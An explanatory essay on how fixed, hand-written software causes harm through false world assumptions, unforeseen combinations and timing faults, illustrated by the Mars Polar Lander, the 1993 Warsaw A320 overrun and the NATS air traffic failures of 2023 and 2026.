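# Can narrow, pre-specified software cause harm through unforeseen situations or misuse?

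## What is pre-specified software, and why might it seem safe?

Pre-specified software follows rules that people wrote in advance and that do not change through learning. The programs that run lifts, traffic lights, payrolls and washing machines are mostly of this kind. Most of them are also narrow, meaning that each does one task or a small set of tasks. A common view is that such software is safe because it has no aims and cannot acquire any, does what people wrote it to do, and stops working when it goes wrong. On this view, speed and scale add no danger, because a harmless program stays harmless however many copies are running. Doubts about its safety come from unforeseen situations and from misuse, which here means any use outside the designers' purpose or assumptions, whether the user is hostile, careless or well meaning.

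### The parts of a small program

A thermostat might read a room's temperature once a minute and control an electric heater. Its *program*, the list of instructions that a computer executes, has three rules. It switches the heater on if the reading is below 19 °C, switches it off if the reading is above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves the heater as it is.

The reading is the *input*. The *state* is the set of values that the program holds in memory at one moment, and here there is only one value, on or off. State matters because of the third rule. At a reading of 20 °C the heater stays on if the room has been warming up and stays off if the room has been cooling down, so nobody could tell from the reading alone what the heater will do. Given the reading and the state together, anybody could. If h(t) is the state and x(t) the reading at minute t, the program is a function f such that

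h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)).

The thermostat is pre-specified because people wrote f, and f doesn't change while the thermostat is installed.

The *specification* is the written statement of what the program must do with its inputs and outputs, which here is roughly the three rules. The *requirement* is what people need to be true in the world when the software is in use, in this case that the room is comfortable and the heater doesn't hurt anyone. The *environment*, which lies between the two, is everything outside the program that it senses, affects or depends on, including the sensor, the heater, the wiring, an open window and the person asleep in the armchair. The specification refers to the sensor's reading rather than to the room itself. If the afternoon sun falls on the sensor, it may read 24 °C when the room is at 16 °C. The heater then stays off, as specified, and the sleeper is cold.

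### Three distinctions

Arguments about whether such programs are safe often confuse three contrasts. The first, between narrow and general, concerns the range of tasks a program can do. *Narrow AI*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines a narrow AI as one that can operate only in a relatively limited domain, such as chess or driving. It treats generality as a matter of degree and places large language models some way along the scale because the domain of text is so large. The second contrast, between hand-coded and learned, concerns whether programmers wrote the rules or the software learned them. The third, between fixed and self-changing, concerns whether the rules change while the software is in use.

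| Program | Range of tasks | Origin of the rules | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Narrow | Hand-coded | Fixed |
| Conventional operating system | Broad | Hand-coded | Fixed |
| Checkers program that learns as it plays | Narrow | Hand-coded, with learned weights | Self-changing |
| The same checkers program with learning switched off | Narrow | Hand-coded, with learned weights | Fixed |
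| Large language model | Fairly general | Learned | Usually fixed between updates |

The checkers program is real. The IBM researcher Arthur Samuel described it in *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), and Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) explained how it worked. Samuel stored a model of the board in the computer and had the program look ahead through the opponent's possible replies and the counter-replies to them. A complete search was impossible because a game contains some 10<sup>40</sup> choices, so Samuel added two routines, one to store past positions with their outcomes and another to improve how the program appraised a position.

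In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described how a game-playing machine chooses a move. The machine scores each legal move on weighted features, such as pieces won or lost and mobility, and plays the move with the best score. In the simplest case the score is a sum, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, where each a is a feature and each w its weight. The weights stay fixed unless the machine is built to learn, in which case it stops from time to time to work out which weights would have corresponded best to won games, then uses those.

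A learning program's weights are values in memory, so mathematically it is also a fixed function, with a larger state. The description "it does only what people programmed it to do" therefore fits every program, including those that learn, and cannot by itself identify a safe class. The thermostat differs from the trained checkers program because a person wrote the rule that connects each reading with a response, and another person can read it, whereas the checkers program's responses depend on numbers that nobody chose. Pre-specified software also includes some awkward cases, such as a chess program that searches for its moves under fixed rules, where people wrote the search method but none of the moves.

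### The argument for safety

Set out in full, the case for the safety of pre-specified software has four premises.

1. The program does only what its programmers coded.
2. Nobody coded a harmful behaviour.
3. So the program does nothing harmful.
4. Added capacity changes how much the program does but not what it does.

Capacity here means a program's computing speed, volume of work, number of copies, connections to other systems, and authority, which is how much its output can affect the world without further approval. The conclusion is that a program safe on one slow machine remains safe however fast, widespread or powerful it becomes.

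Premise 1 depends on whether attackers can make fixed software do things nobody coded. Premise 2 depends on how well designers can foresee the situations their program will meet, and on whether testing or proof can make up for what they miss. Premise 3 is an inference from premises 1 and 2. It fails if software that follows its specification can still cause an accident, if users and operators can make working software dangerous, or if people can do harm entirely within a program's rules. Premise 4 raises the questions of whether a fixed program stays safe when it gains capacity, and how large the harm can be if it does not.

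The word "coded" in this argument could mean either the instructions the programmer typed or the behaviour the programmer intended. If it means the instructions, premise 1 is close to a truism, and premise 2 is easy to grant because "switch the heater on" is not a harmful instruction. But premise 3 does not follow, since switching the heater on may do no harm on Monday and start a fire on Tuesday, when somebody has hung a towel over it. If "coded" means the intended behaviour, premise 3 follows well enough, but premise 1 becomes a bold claim about the programmer's foresight. The argument looks strong largely because a reader can switch between the two meanings without noticing.

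In Burck's article, the psychologist Ulric Neisser said that people expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, but can count on a computer only in situations its programmer anticipated. He thought this mattered little in technical applications, where the criteria of success are fairly simple, but a great deal in social, economic or military decisions. Burck also cited David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had written in *Science* about the misuse of computers. They worried that planners might accept a highway route that a computer had plotted from physical factors alone, although nobody had programmed it to avoid making the landscape uglier. Burck found such warnings one-sided because they assumed that people would take the worst possible course, but granted that the warnings had some merit.

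The argument is partly right. The thermostat's only outputs are on and off, so no reading, however strange, will make it unlock the front door or send an email. When a program has few possible outputs and controls equipment that can do little damage, those limits are a safeguard, and an engineer can confirm them by reading the code and the wiring diagram.

### Wiener and Samuel

The best-known dispute over premise 1 took place in *Science* in 1960. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His article attacked the view, which he ascribed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He wrote that people often took this to mean that a machine must remain under the control of its makers, who could interfere with it or change its policy at any time.

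Wiener rejected the whole attitude, but his argument is strongest against the inference that people can control a machine because they made it. He conceded that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But machines act far faster than people over a limited range of operations, so this understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, too late for criticism to prevent anything. An off switch does not solve the problem, because human control works by feedback and needs information as well as the power to act. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs.

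Wiener's main case was the learning machine. He noted that checkers programs could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and to that extent had escaped their maker's fully effective control. He feared that a machine trained on war games might produce a policy that won on points at the cost of national survival. Only two of his examples bear directly on software that does not learn. One is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. The other is a remark that non-learning automata were probably already in use for push-button war. The first is a thought experiment and the second a guess, so neither is evidence of actual harm. Still, the bottle factory could ruin its owner without learning or even running very fast,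 if the owner hears about the market too late. Wiener also applied his point about time scales to any two controllers that work together at very different speeds, which includes a fixed program and its operator.

In his reply that September, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that, except for infrequent malfunctions, any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by rules the programmer also specified. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes his rebuttal: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

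Much of Samuel's argument answers a claim Wiener had not made. Samuel was talking about where a machine's purposes come from, and Wiener about whether people can correct the machine in time, so both can be right. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) sets out a philosophical position that allows for this, in which a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer. On this view, surprising behaviour does not prove that a machine has an independent will, which is Samuel's point. But designing a machine does not prevent it from surprising the designer. Samuel's own account of the checkers program supports Wiener's concern. He told Burck that the machine beat him through infallible memory, accuracy and speed, which let it complete in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. Nobody can check an analysis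 of that length during the game.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about what it takes to write a program. Samuel held that instructing a machine to be intelligent requires a higher level of understanding than the machine will display, so human control would grow with human understanding and people would necessarily remain in charge. Wiener thought that people could set a machine going and understand it only afterwards. The checkers program partly supports both views, because it never did anything except play checkers, but Samuel, who knew every instruction in it, could not foresee its play well enough to win.

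Samuel did not soften his view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man, and Samuel (1981), in drafts of a commentary on an earlier paper of Wiener's, accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". In the same drafts, though, he endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of the machine are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". This remark blames people for the dangers, but a program with no will of its own could still do harm, so Samuel's position supports premise 3 less than it first appears to.

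Wiener came closer to the case of fixed software in *God and Golem, Inc*, where he argued that automation is likely to be as literal as the magic in folk tales, which grants what people ask for and not what they should have asked for. Designers must therefore foresee every step of the process, whereas a person doing the job could look a little way ahead and adjust as difficulties arose. He also made a point that bears on premise 4: a partial view of human purposes had been fairly harmless in the past because people lacked the technical means to act on it, and greater means would remove that protection.

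### Failure as a halt

A commenter in an online argument about AI risk made a more recent version of the safety claim by comparing narrow AI with general AI. According to the commenter, both can in principle behave as people intend. Narrow AI departs from those intentions when it is broken, for example when it mismanages memory. It then crashes, freezes or halts, and generally harms its own functioning. Within limits on resources, space or running time, it does only what people programmed it to do, unless it has a fatal flaw. General AI, the commenter claimed, fails while working superhumanly well, and always removes or bypasses its limits.

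The commenter presented this comparison to an opponent and asked where it was wrong. The entries for general AI are so extreme that they seem to describe the opponent's view more than the commenter's own. The broader argument was about existential risk, the threat of human extinction or something comparably final, so the comparison need not mean that narrow programs never hurt anyone. But it doesn't fully account for the harm narrow software can do when it fails. In the commenter's example, an autonomous car that fails usually enters a safe mode and halts, or else crashes, and a car crash may kill people, whereas a program that crashes just stops running.

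An engineer also has to design a system to halt harmlessly. Wiener's example of a failsafe design was a pump that breaks down by emptying itself of water instead of exploding under pressure. He thought the technique useful against a danger that people already understand, but of very little value against one they have not recognised.

Some flaws also don't stop a program from running. If the thermostat's programmer mistypes one digit and enters 91 instead of 21, the program still reads the temperature every minute and applies its three rules correctly, but once the heater comes on, it stays on. In the comparison, only general AI fails this way, with every capability intact but the wrong result.

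## How can software that follows its specification cause an accident?

Software can follow its specification in every detail and still cause an accident, because reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability means doing what the specification states every time, while safety means not causing harm. A thermostat can be perfectly reliable and still burn the house down by switching on a heater with a towel over it. This differs from the case of the thermostat whose programmer typed 91 instead of 21. That thermostat breaks its specification, and anyone who compares the code with the document can find the mistake.

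A system can also stay safe when one of its components is unreliable. Johnson and Holloway's *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering* describes a Boeing 717 whose right engine lost power minutes after take-off in October 2002. The engine's electronic controller had two channels so that one could take over from the other, but corrupted memory had disabled one channel and cracked solder joints had disabled the other. The controller cut power to a fuel valve, a spring closed the valve, and the engine stopped. The pilots landed safely using the other engine, and nobody was hurt. About three weeks later, the same aircraft's left engine also lost power, again without injuries. Safety therefore depends on the whole system, including its people, and can't be judged from one component alone.

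### The program, the world and the requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the standard account of this gap in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Requirements engineering means finding out what people need a system to achieve. Zave writes that its only subject matter is the environment. According to Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997), a specification gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. This makes the programmer's job easier, but somebody else then has to understand the environment correctly.

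The relation between the parts fits on one line:

W, S ⊢ R

Here S is the specification, R is the requirement and W is a set of assumptions about the world. The symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left together logically guarantee the one on its right. The programmer's separate job is to make the program satisfy S.

Now suppose W is false. The program still satisfies S, and R still follows from W and S together, but because W is false, R is no longer guaranteed. R may hold thousands of times by luck. When it fails, comparing the code with the specification will reveal no error.

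Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses a car's automatic handbrake as its running example. The brake needs to come off when the driver wants to drive away. The software cannot sense what she wants, so its specification requires it to release the brake when the engine speeds up. This relies on the ordinary assumption that the engine speeds up only when she wants to drive away, but it also speeds up when the air conditioning starts. If she parks on a hill on a hot day and turns on the cooling, the car could start rolling even though the software is working as specified.

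Van Lamsweerde also sorts the contents of W by how much designers can rely on them. Laws of nature hold regardless of what people do. A hypothesis, for example that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 °C, may be wrong. An expectation about people, for example that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator, depends on behaviour that the machine cannot enforce.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, a mission managed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting as planned before entering the atmosphere and never resumed contact. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable cause to the software that shut down the descent engines. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds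 of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them.

In terms of the relation, the case looks like this:

- **Requirement:** the engines fire until a leg touches the ground, then stop at once.
- **Specification:** the software reads each sensor 100 times a second. When the shutdown function becomes active, at an altitude of 40 metres, it rejects any sensor that shows touchdown on two consecutive readings. It stops the engines on two consecutive touchdown readings from any sensor it has not rejected.
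- **Hidden assumption:** a working sensor gives two such readings only when its leg is on the ground.

The assumption was false. About 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, its legs swung out, and the jolt could make a sensor signal touchdown for a few milliseconds. On the board's reconstruction, the program recorded this as a touchdown for that leg, and no instruction cleared the record. Roughly a minute later, at 40 metres, the program checked the sensors. The jolt was over, so the sensor read correctly and passed as healthy. This met all three conditions for stopping the engines: a recorded touchdown, a healthy sensor and an active shutdown function. The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at about 22.

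Whether a false signal stopped the engines depended on its length and timing. The readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal shorter than that could never appear in two consecutive readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths, the result depended on when the signal began, and a 12-millisecond signal had about a one-in-five chance of appearing in two. Engineers twice deployed the legs of a sister lander in a cold vacuum chamber. The three legs gave signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds the first time and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds the second, so each trial included a signal long enough to be certain to stop the engines.

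The requirements document for the whole lander prohibited any use of the sensor data above 12 metres, later changed to 40, but that clause was lost when engineers turned the document into a software specification. The code therefore followed its specification but violated the original requirement. The omission could be called a clerical error rather than a hidden assumption, but the clause did not mention false signals either, so a programmer who read it would not have learned what it was for. The people who wrote the rule did not know about the false signals, although tests had already revealed them to the mechanical engineers. The JPL Special Review Board suggests that those engineers may not have told their software colleagues in time.

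Two precautions also contributed to the danger. The software began reading the sensors long before it needed them because sudden changes in processor load had caused problems on earlier missions. The check at 40 metres was meant to catch faulty sensors, but the fault had already passed by then.

The board had "little doubt" about the probable cause, but it had no direct evidence because the lander sent no data during its descent. It could not rule out other failures, including an earlier one that would have destroyed the lander before this code mattered. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, a summary of a second inquiry, also names the false leg signals as the most probable cause, but that inquiry relied on the same tests and so adds little independent support. Before the landing, a team of over 50 senior engineers had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure,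 but the contractor's description of the design and testing satisfied them that it would not happen. The next lander project corrected the program by adding one line that cleared the record before each new check.

### Warsaw, 1993

An airliner's engines can reverse their thrust to slow it on the runway, but doing this in the air is especially dangerous. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) uses this example to teach how a specification relates to a requirement. The requirement is that reverse thrust be available when the aircraft is moving on the runway and at no other time. Software cannot sense a runway, so in Easterbrook's simplified version the specification allows reverse thrust if and only if sensors show the wheels turning. This meets the requirement if wheels turn when and only when the aircraft is moving on a runway. Easterbrook's counterexample to this assumption is Lufthansa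 flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a storm on 14 September 1993.

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the full rule. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, would deploy only if both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers needed both legs compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that also depended on wheel speed. The hidden assumption was that an aircraft will put its weight on both legs or spin up both sets of wheels almost immediately after landing.

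The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual, as their manual advised. The control tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but by then it had swung behind them, and at touchdown it added about 18 knots to their ground speed. The aircraft was banked about three degrees to the right to counter the crosswind and touched down on its right landing gear leg first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. It bounced, which gave the crew the false impression that both legs were on the ground.

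The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which did not work, and asked his colleague for help. Four seconds after the first contact, the crew had the reverse levers fully set, with no effect. The aircraft was still fast enough for its wings to carry much of its weight, and the recorders did not register the left leg's touchdown until nine seconds after the right's. In that time the aircraft covered 755 metres, over a quarter of the runway, and slowed only from 170 to 154 knots. Then the systems responded as the rule provided, with the spoilers fully up after two seconds and the reversers at full power after five. The aircraft still left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Of the 70 people on board, the captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

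Spoilers press an aircraft onto its wheels by removing lift, but the rule kept these spoilers from rising until the aircraft was already pressing on its wheels or the wheels were spinning fast. On a normal landing, this does not matter because enough weight settles onto the wheels without the spoilers' help. A fast, light landing on a wet runway, like this one, delays both the weight on the wheels and their spin just when the crew most need to brake.

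The flight recorders survived, so the sequence of events is far more certain here than on Mars, but how much the braking rule contributed is less clear. The Main Commission blamed the overrun on the delay combined with heavy rain and a strong tailwind. It also faulted the crew, who had switched off the weather radar, had not acted on a cockpit display that showed the tailwind above the permitted limit, and did not break off the landing. The tyres were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, probably from the start, and three of the four main tyres were badly worn. As a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the aircraft would have needed about 1,960 metres to stop if it had slowed from first contact at the average rate it managed later, and it had about 2,030. Without the delay, it might well have stopped in time, but the speed, wind and water left almost no margin.

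The two rules failed in opposite ways. The lander's software shut down the engines after a signal from a single leg, because a late shutdown could tip the lander over, so one false signal was enough to trigger it. The Airbus's software required evidence from both legs before it allowed braking, because braking in the air could be fatal, and the evidence came too late. Making either test stricter or looser would have reduced one danger but increased the other.

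### Leveson's five spacecraft

Nancy Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compares five losses from 1996 to 1999 to find out whether such accidents have common causes. Two were Mars Polar Lander and the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried software from its slower predecessor. Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere too low because a file on the ground gave thruster data in English units instead of metric. A Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit. Controllers lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory, for about four months.

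Leveson, an engineer at MIT, searched the official accident reports for what she calls systemic factors, the reasons people made the technical errors and failed to catch them. When a report attributed an accident to software but didn't explain how the fault got there, she looked for other accounts.

She found that in all five cases the software did something wrong rather than simply stopping. In most of them, the components met their specifications and the harm came from how they interacted. She sorted the common factors into three groups. The first was a weak safety culture, above all complacency about software that had worked before. The second was organisational. Responsibility was so finely divided that nobody was responsible for the whole, and information did not reach the people who needed it. The third was technical, and included poor specifications, weak reviews, unrealistic tests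 and functions that the mission did not need.

The Titan launch combined several of these problems. An engineer had entered a wrong constant, so the software reported that the rocket was not rolling, even on the launch pad, where it should have registered the Earth's rotation. A guidance engineer noticed and left a voicemail for the contractor, but the contractor's engineers never spoke to her directly, and the launch went ahead.

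Leveson concludes that in every case, except perhaps the Titan, the software did what people had required of it and the requirements were wrong. Her own evidence suggests that the Climate Orbiter may be another exception. According to its developers, the interface specification called for metric units, and the program violated it because somebody replaced an old equation with a new one without carrying over the conversion factor. She also reports a conflicting account in which nobody had specified the units. Strictly counted, three or four of the five accidents fit her description. The study also can't show how much complacent managers and muddled specifications raise the risk, because it doesn't compare these accidents with successful missions, which may have had the same problems.

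An earlier study by Robyn Lutz, which Leveson cites, provides better evidence because Lutz did not choose cases for their bad outcomes. She examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially dangerous errors arose most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft.

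Johnson and Holloway warn against blaming requirements too readily. After any accident, somebody can say that a better requirement would have prevented it, and investigators who stop there may miss other causes, such as the cracked solder in the Boeing's engine controller. They also show that the statistics vary widely. A review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive attributed 40% of the process control incidents it studied to requirements. One analysis of over 1,000 bug reports put the figure at 24%, while another, of more than 16,000, put it at 8%. Johnson and Holloway attribute the difference between the two bug analyses to how each analyst classified the bugs. Such accidents do happen, but it is unclear how common they are.

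### Blame and hazard

A defender of pre-specified software can accept all of this and reply that people made all of these mistakes. Engineers left out the clause about the sensor data and chose the conditions for the spoilers. On this view, the engineers were responsible for the harm because the software only followed their specification. Samuel made much the same complaint about Wiener's followers.

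*Software Never Fails*, a blog essay on Entropic Thoughts, defines a failure as an event in which a part that used to work stops working, as when a fan blade snaps. It argues that software cannot fail in this sense because it is pure design and does not wear out, so any mistake in it was there from the first day. The essay uses this to argue for more caution, since engineers who look only for parts that might break will overlook accidents in which nothing breaks. Nor can they guard against a design mistake by adding a spare copy of the program, as they would add a spare part to guard against wear, because the copy contains the same mistake.

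A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to harm, and assigning blame does not remove it. Even if an inquiry had held the Warsaw crew entirely responsible, the next crew to touch down fast and lightly on one leg, on a flooded runway, would still have had to wait for their spoilers. In the Mars case, the added line of code removed the danger, and would have done so whether or not anyone found out who had dropped the clause.

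The objection also undermines the claim it is meant to defend, that a program is safe because nobody coded anything harmful. If the program is safe only when its designers have made no mistake about legs, wheels, wind and water, its safety depends on their knowledge of the world, and the fixed rules add nothing to it. At Warsaw, checking the braking logic against its specification would have revealed no error. To find the problem, someone would have had to think of a fast, banked landing on a wet runway with a tailwind.

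## Why can designers not foresee every situation?

None of the conditions at Warsaw was unusual on its own, but they happened together. Designers can also miss a condition because nobody thought to list it, or fail to consider that ordinary events might happen in an unusual order or at a bad time. Listing more conditions helps only with omissions, and it makes the problem of combinations worse because each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations.

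### Conditions nobody listed

The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the name *qualification problem* to the difficulty of stating a rule about the world together with all its exceptions. One of his examples was a rowing boat. A rule might state that people who have a boat can cross a river. They can't if the oars are missing, so the rule needs an exception, and it needs others for broken rowlocks and for a leak. However long the list grows, a reader can think of something else. Written out, the rule has the form

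boat ∧ ¬E₁ ∧ ¬E₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Eₙ → the people can cross

where each E is an exception, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Adding exceptions costs more than the designer's time. Before the program can apply the rule, it has to establish that every E is false, so a rule with a thousand exceptions may be accurate and still useless.

McCarthy's remedy was to let programs assume that things are normal unless they have information to the contrary, and withdraw that conclusion if they get some. People reason this way all the time, and it lets a program act even when its list of possible problems is incomplete. But somebody still has to tell the program that leaks matter, and something has to detect the leak, or the program will keep assuming that a leaking boat is sound.

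In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy applied the same kind of criticism to MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial blood infections and meningitis. MYCIN used several hundred if-then rules about bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, which its builders had drawn from medical experts. The rules did not represent doctors, hospitals, illness, death or events that unfold over time.

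McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. He wrote that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the course ended, because cholera causes diarrhoea so severe that dehydration can kill within hours. McCarthy assumed that the doctor would know this and treat the diarrhoea as well.

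No patient died in this way. The example is a prediction about a program working outside its field, since cholera is an infection of the gut. It is still a good illustration because nothing in the recommendation is false. Tetracycline does work against cholera, but the patient must live long enough to finish the course. That condition is so obvious to a doctor that no expert would think to mention it to a programmer. MYCIN's builders could have added a rule about fluids for cholera patients, but every other unstated assumption would have remained. The program was reasonably safe because a doctor read its advice.

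The qualification problem does not affect some programs. The rules of checkers define everything that can happen on the board, so Samuel did not have to plan for anything else when he wrote his checkers program. The same is true of a program that sorts a list of names. But when a program's symbols stand for boats, patients or aircraft, the possible exceptions are endless.

### Known conditions in a new combination

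Thirty yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or just over a billion. Designers may understand every condition and still not know what their program will do in most of the combinations.

When UK air traffic control failed on 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace, was using a program called FPRSA-R to translate flight plans into a format that its older flight data system could read. The program also had to extract the UK part of each route. Each plan it received contained the airline's original plan and a fuller list of waypoints, the named points along a route, which the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol had added.

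At 08:32 that morning the program received the plan for a transatlantic flight that would cross the UK without landing. NATS (2023) set out what happened next in a preliminary report:

1. In the fuller list, the program found the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace.
2. It looked for the entry point in the airline's own plan, starting from the beginning, and found it.
3. It looked there for the exit point, working backwards from the end. The exit point was missing, which was quite normal, as airlines do not have to name it.
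4. It took the next waypoint after the exit from the fuller list and looked for that instead. This was missing too.
5. It tried the waypoint after that and found a match. But the match was a different place with the same name, about 4,000 nautical miles away, near the start of the route.
6. It could not make a UK section out of the real entry point and the false exit. It raised a critical exception, an error for which it had no remedy left, and stopped processing flight plans.

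The backup then took over. It had separate hardware, power and data feeds, which would have protected the service if a machine had broken down. But it used the same rules, so when it read the same plan, it made the same false match and stopped too. Both systems had stopped less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived. *Software Never Fails* describes this weakness of spare copies, which only a backup with different logic could have avoided.

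NATS listed the necessary conditions for the failure in its final report. The route had to contain two waypoints with the same name, both outside the UK and on opposite sides of it. One had to be close enough to the exit point for the search to reach it. The airline's plan had to name the distant waypoint but omit both the nearby one and the exit point. If any one of these conditions had not been met, the plan would have gone through.

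Duplicate names were a known problem. International bodies had been trying to eliminate them, and standards required places that shared a name to be far apart so that nobody would confuse them. This precaution makes sense for pilots, who know roughly where they are. But the program compared only names, so it had matched two places that were 4,000 miles apart.

FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without losing both the main system and the backup. NATS concluded that nobody could have filed a plan with these characteristics before. Engineers had used old plans as test data, so their tests were unlikely to reveal the problem, no matter how many plans they ran.

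The case was only partly a failure of foresight. NATS had written a guide to how the program should extract the UK part of a route, and it included logic that would have handled this plan, but the manufacturer's programmers accidentally left that logic out. NATS had not made every step in the guide a formal requirement, and its tests concentrated on the final output. The omission resembles the loss of a clause from the Mars Polar Lander's software specification. NATS also maintains that the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict. The guide could still have covered it, because a well-chosen general rule covers cases its author never imagined. Designers who find such rules do not have to foresee every combination, but they can't tell from the rules alone which combinations they have failed to cover.

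Combinations are even harder to foresee when the parts belong to different organisations. On 13 November 2026 a network failure halted flights across the United States. According to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, the contractor L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse when a circuit changed from copper to optical fibre. The mismatch set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. The head of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary's equipment was involved, had said the week before that the device was not a router and had worked as L3Harris configured it. If both companies are right about their own part, the fault lay in how the parts worked together.

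### Familiar events at the wrong moment

A program can receive only valid inputs, in a combination it has handled many times, and still go wrong because of when they arrive. Programmers call this a *race condition* because the result depends on which of two activities reaches a shared value first.

Suppose a bank account holds £100. One task adds a wage of £50 and another subtracts a bill of £30, so the balance should end at £120. Each task reads the balance, does its sum and writes the answer back. The wage task reads £100, but before it can write its answer, the computer interrupts it to run the bill task, which also reads £100 and writes £70. The wage task then resumes with the old figure and writes £150. The bank has lost £30, even though both tasks did their arithmetic correctly.

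If the interruption comes a moment earlier or later, the balance is right, so anyone who reruns the program to look for the fault will probably see it work. Designers also cannot easily check every possible order of steps, since two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. The program is in principle as predictable as the thermostat, but its state now includes a half-finished sum that exists too briefly for any operator to inspect.

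The UK air traffic failure of 8 September 2026 fits this pattern. It began in the National Airspace System (NAS), the flight data system to which FPRSA-R sends its translated plans. The NAS allocates squawk codes, which aircraft transmit so that controllers can match a dot on the radar to a flight plan. Airways Magazine's *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect* gives the sequence of events from NATS's preliminary report.

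At 10:00 somebody manually requested a code. The request was valid and the attached flight plan was normal. While the NAS was processing the request, a higher-priority message arrived, so the system paused the request, as designed. A software defect then caused it to resume the request incorrectly and produce corrupted data, which affected some later updates to flight data.

The defect mattered only if the second message arrived during the millisecond or so when the request was partway through updating a value. According to the report, the update would have finished normally if the message had arrived one millisecond earlier or later. NATS called the defect "legacy" and previously unknown, so it had been present in working software without ordinary use exposing it.

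At 10:02 the link dropped between the NAS and London Area Control, the centre that handles high-altitude flights over England and Wales. It came back after 45 seconds, and engineers found no hardware fault. NATS needed about two and a half hours to recognise the scale of the problem, according to Eastern Eye's *How did a software glitch lasting milliseconds ground thousands of flights?*. Controllers at London Area Control lost some of their live flight data and had to hand aircraft over to neighbouring centres manually, though they could still see the aircraft on radar and speak to the pilots. NATS handled 6,094 flights that day instead of the expected 8,000 or so (NATS, 2026).

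This account comes from the operator, NATS, and is provisional. When NATS published it, investigators were still working out the exact timing and whether anything else in the system had made the defect more likely to cause trouble. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, has not yet published its own review. The CAA's initial report is due by the end of January 2027 and its final report by 8 March, according to Reuters' *UK to probe air traffic control glitch that grounded thousands of flights* (2026).

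NATS corrected the waypoint fault within 21 days of the 2023 failure. The CAA's inquiry into that failure also made wider recommendations, including one on contingency plans, and CAA (2026) declared the last of them complete in June. That September, an unrelated defect in a different program caused the next failure. Better contingency plans may have made this failure less disruptive, but repairing the first fault could not have revealed the second.

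### The default rule: "if unsure, stop"

A defender of fixed software can reply that designers do not need to foresee everything. They can list the situations they have provided for and add a rule that the program must stop in any other situation. Logically, this leaves no gaps, because "any other situation" includes those nobody thought of.

A program responds only to its inputs and its state. When an unforeseen situation produces the same inputs and state as a familiar one, the program treats the two alike. In the notation used for the thermostat, if h and x are the same in both situations, then so is f(h, x), and no rule inside f can separate them. For example, the thermostat with the sun on its sensor receives an ordinary reading. The last rule applies only to situations that produce unfamiliar inputs or an unfamiliar state.

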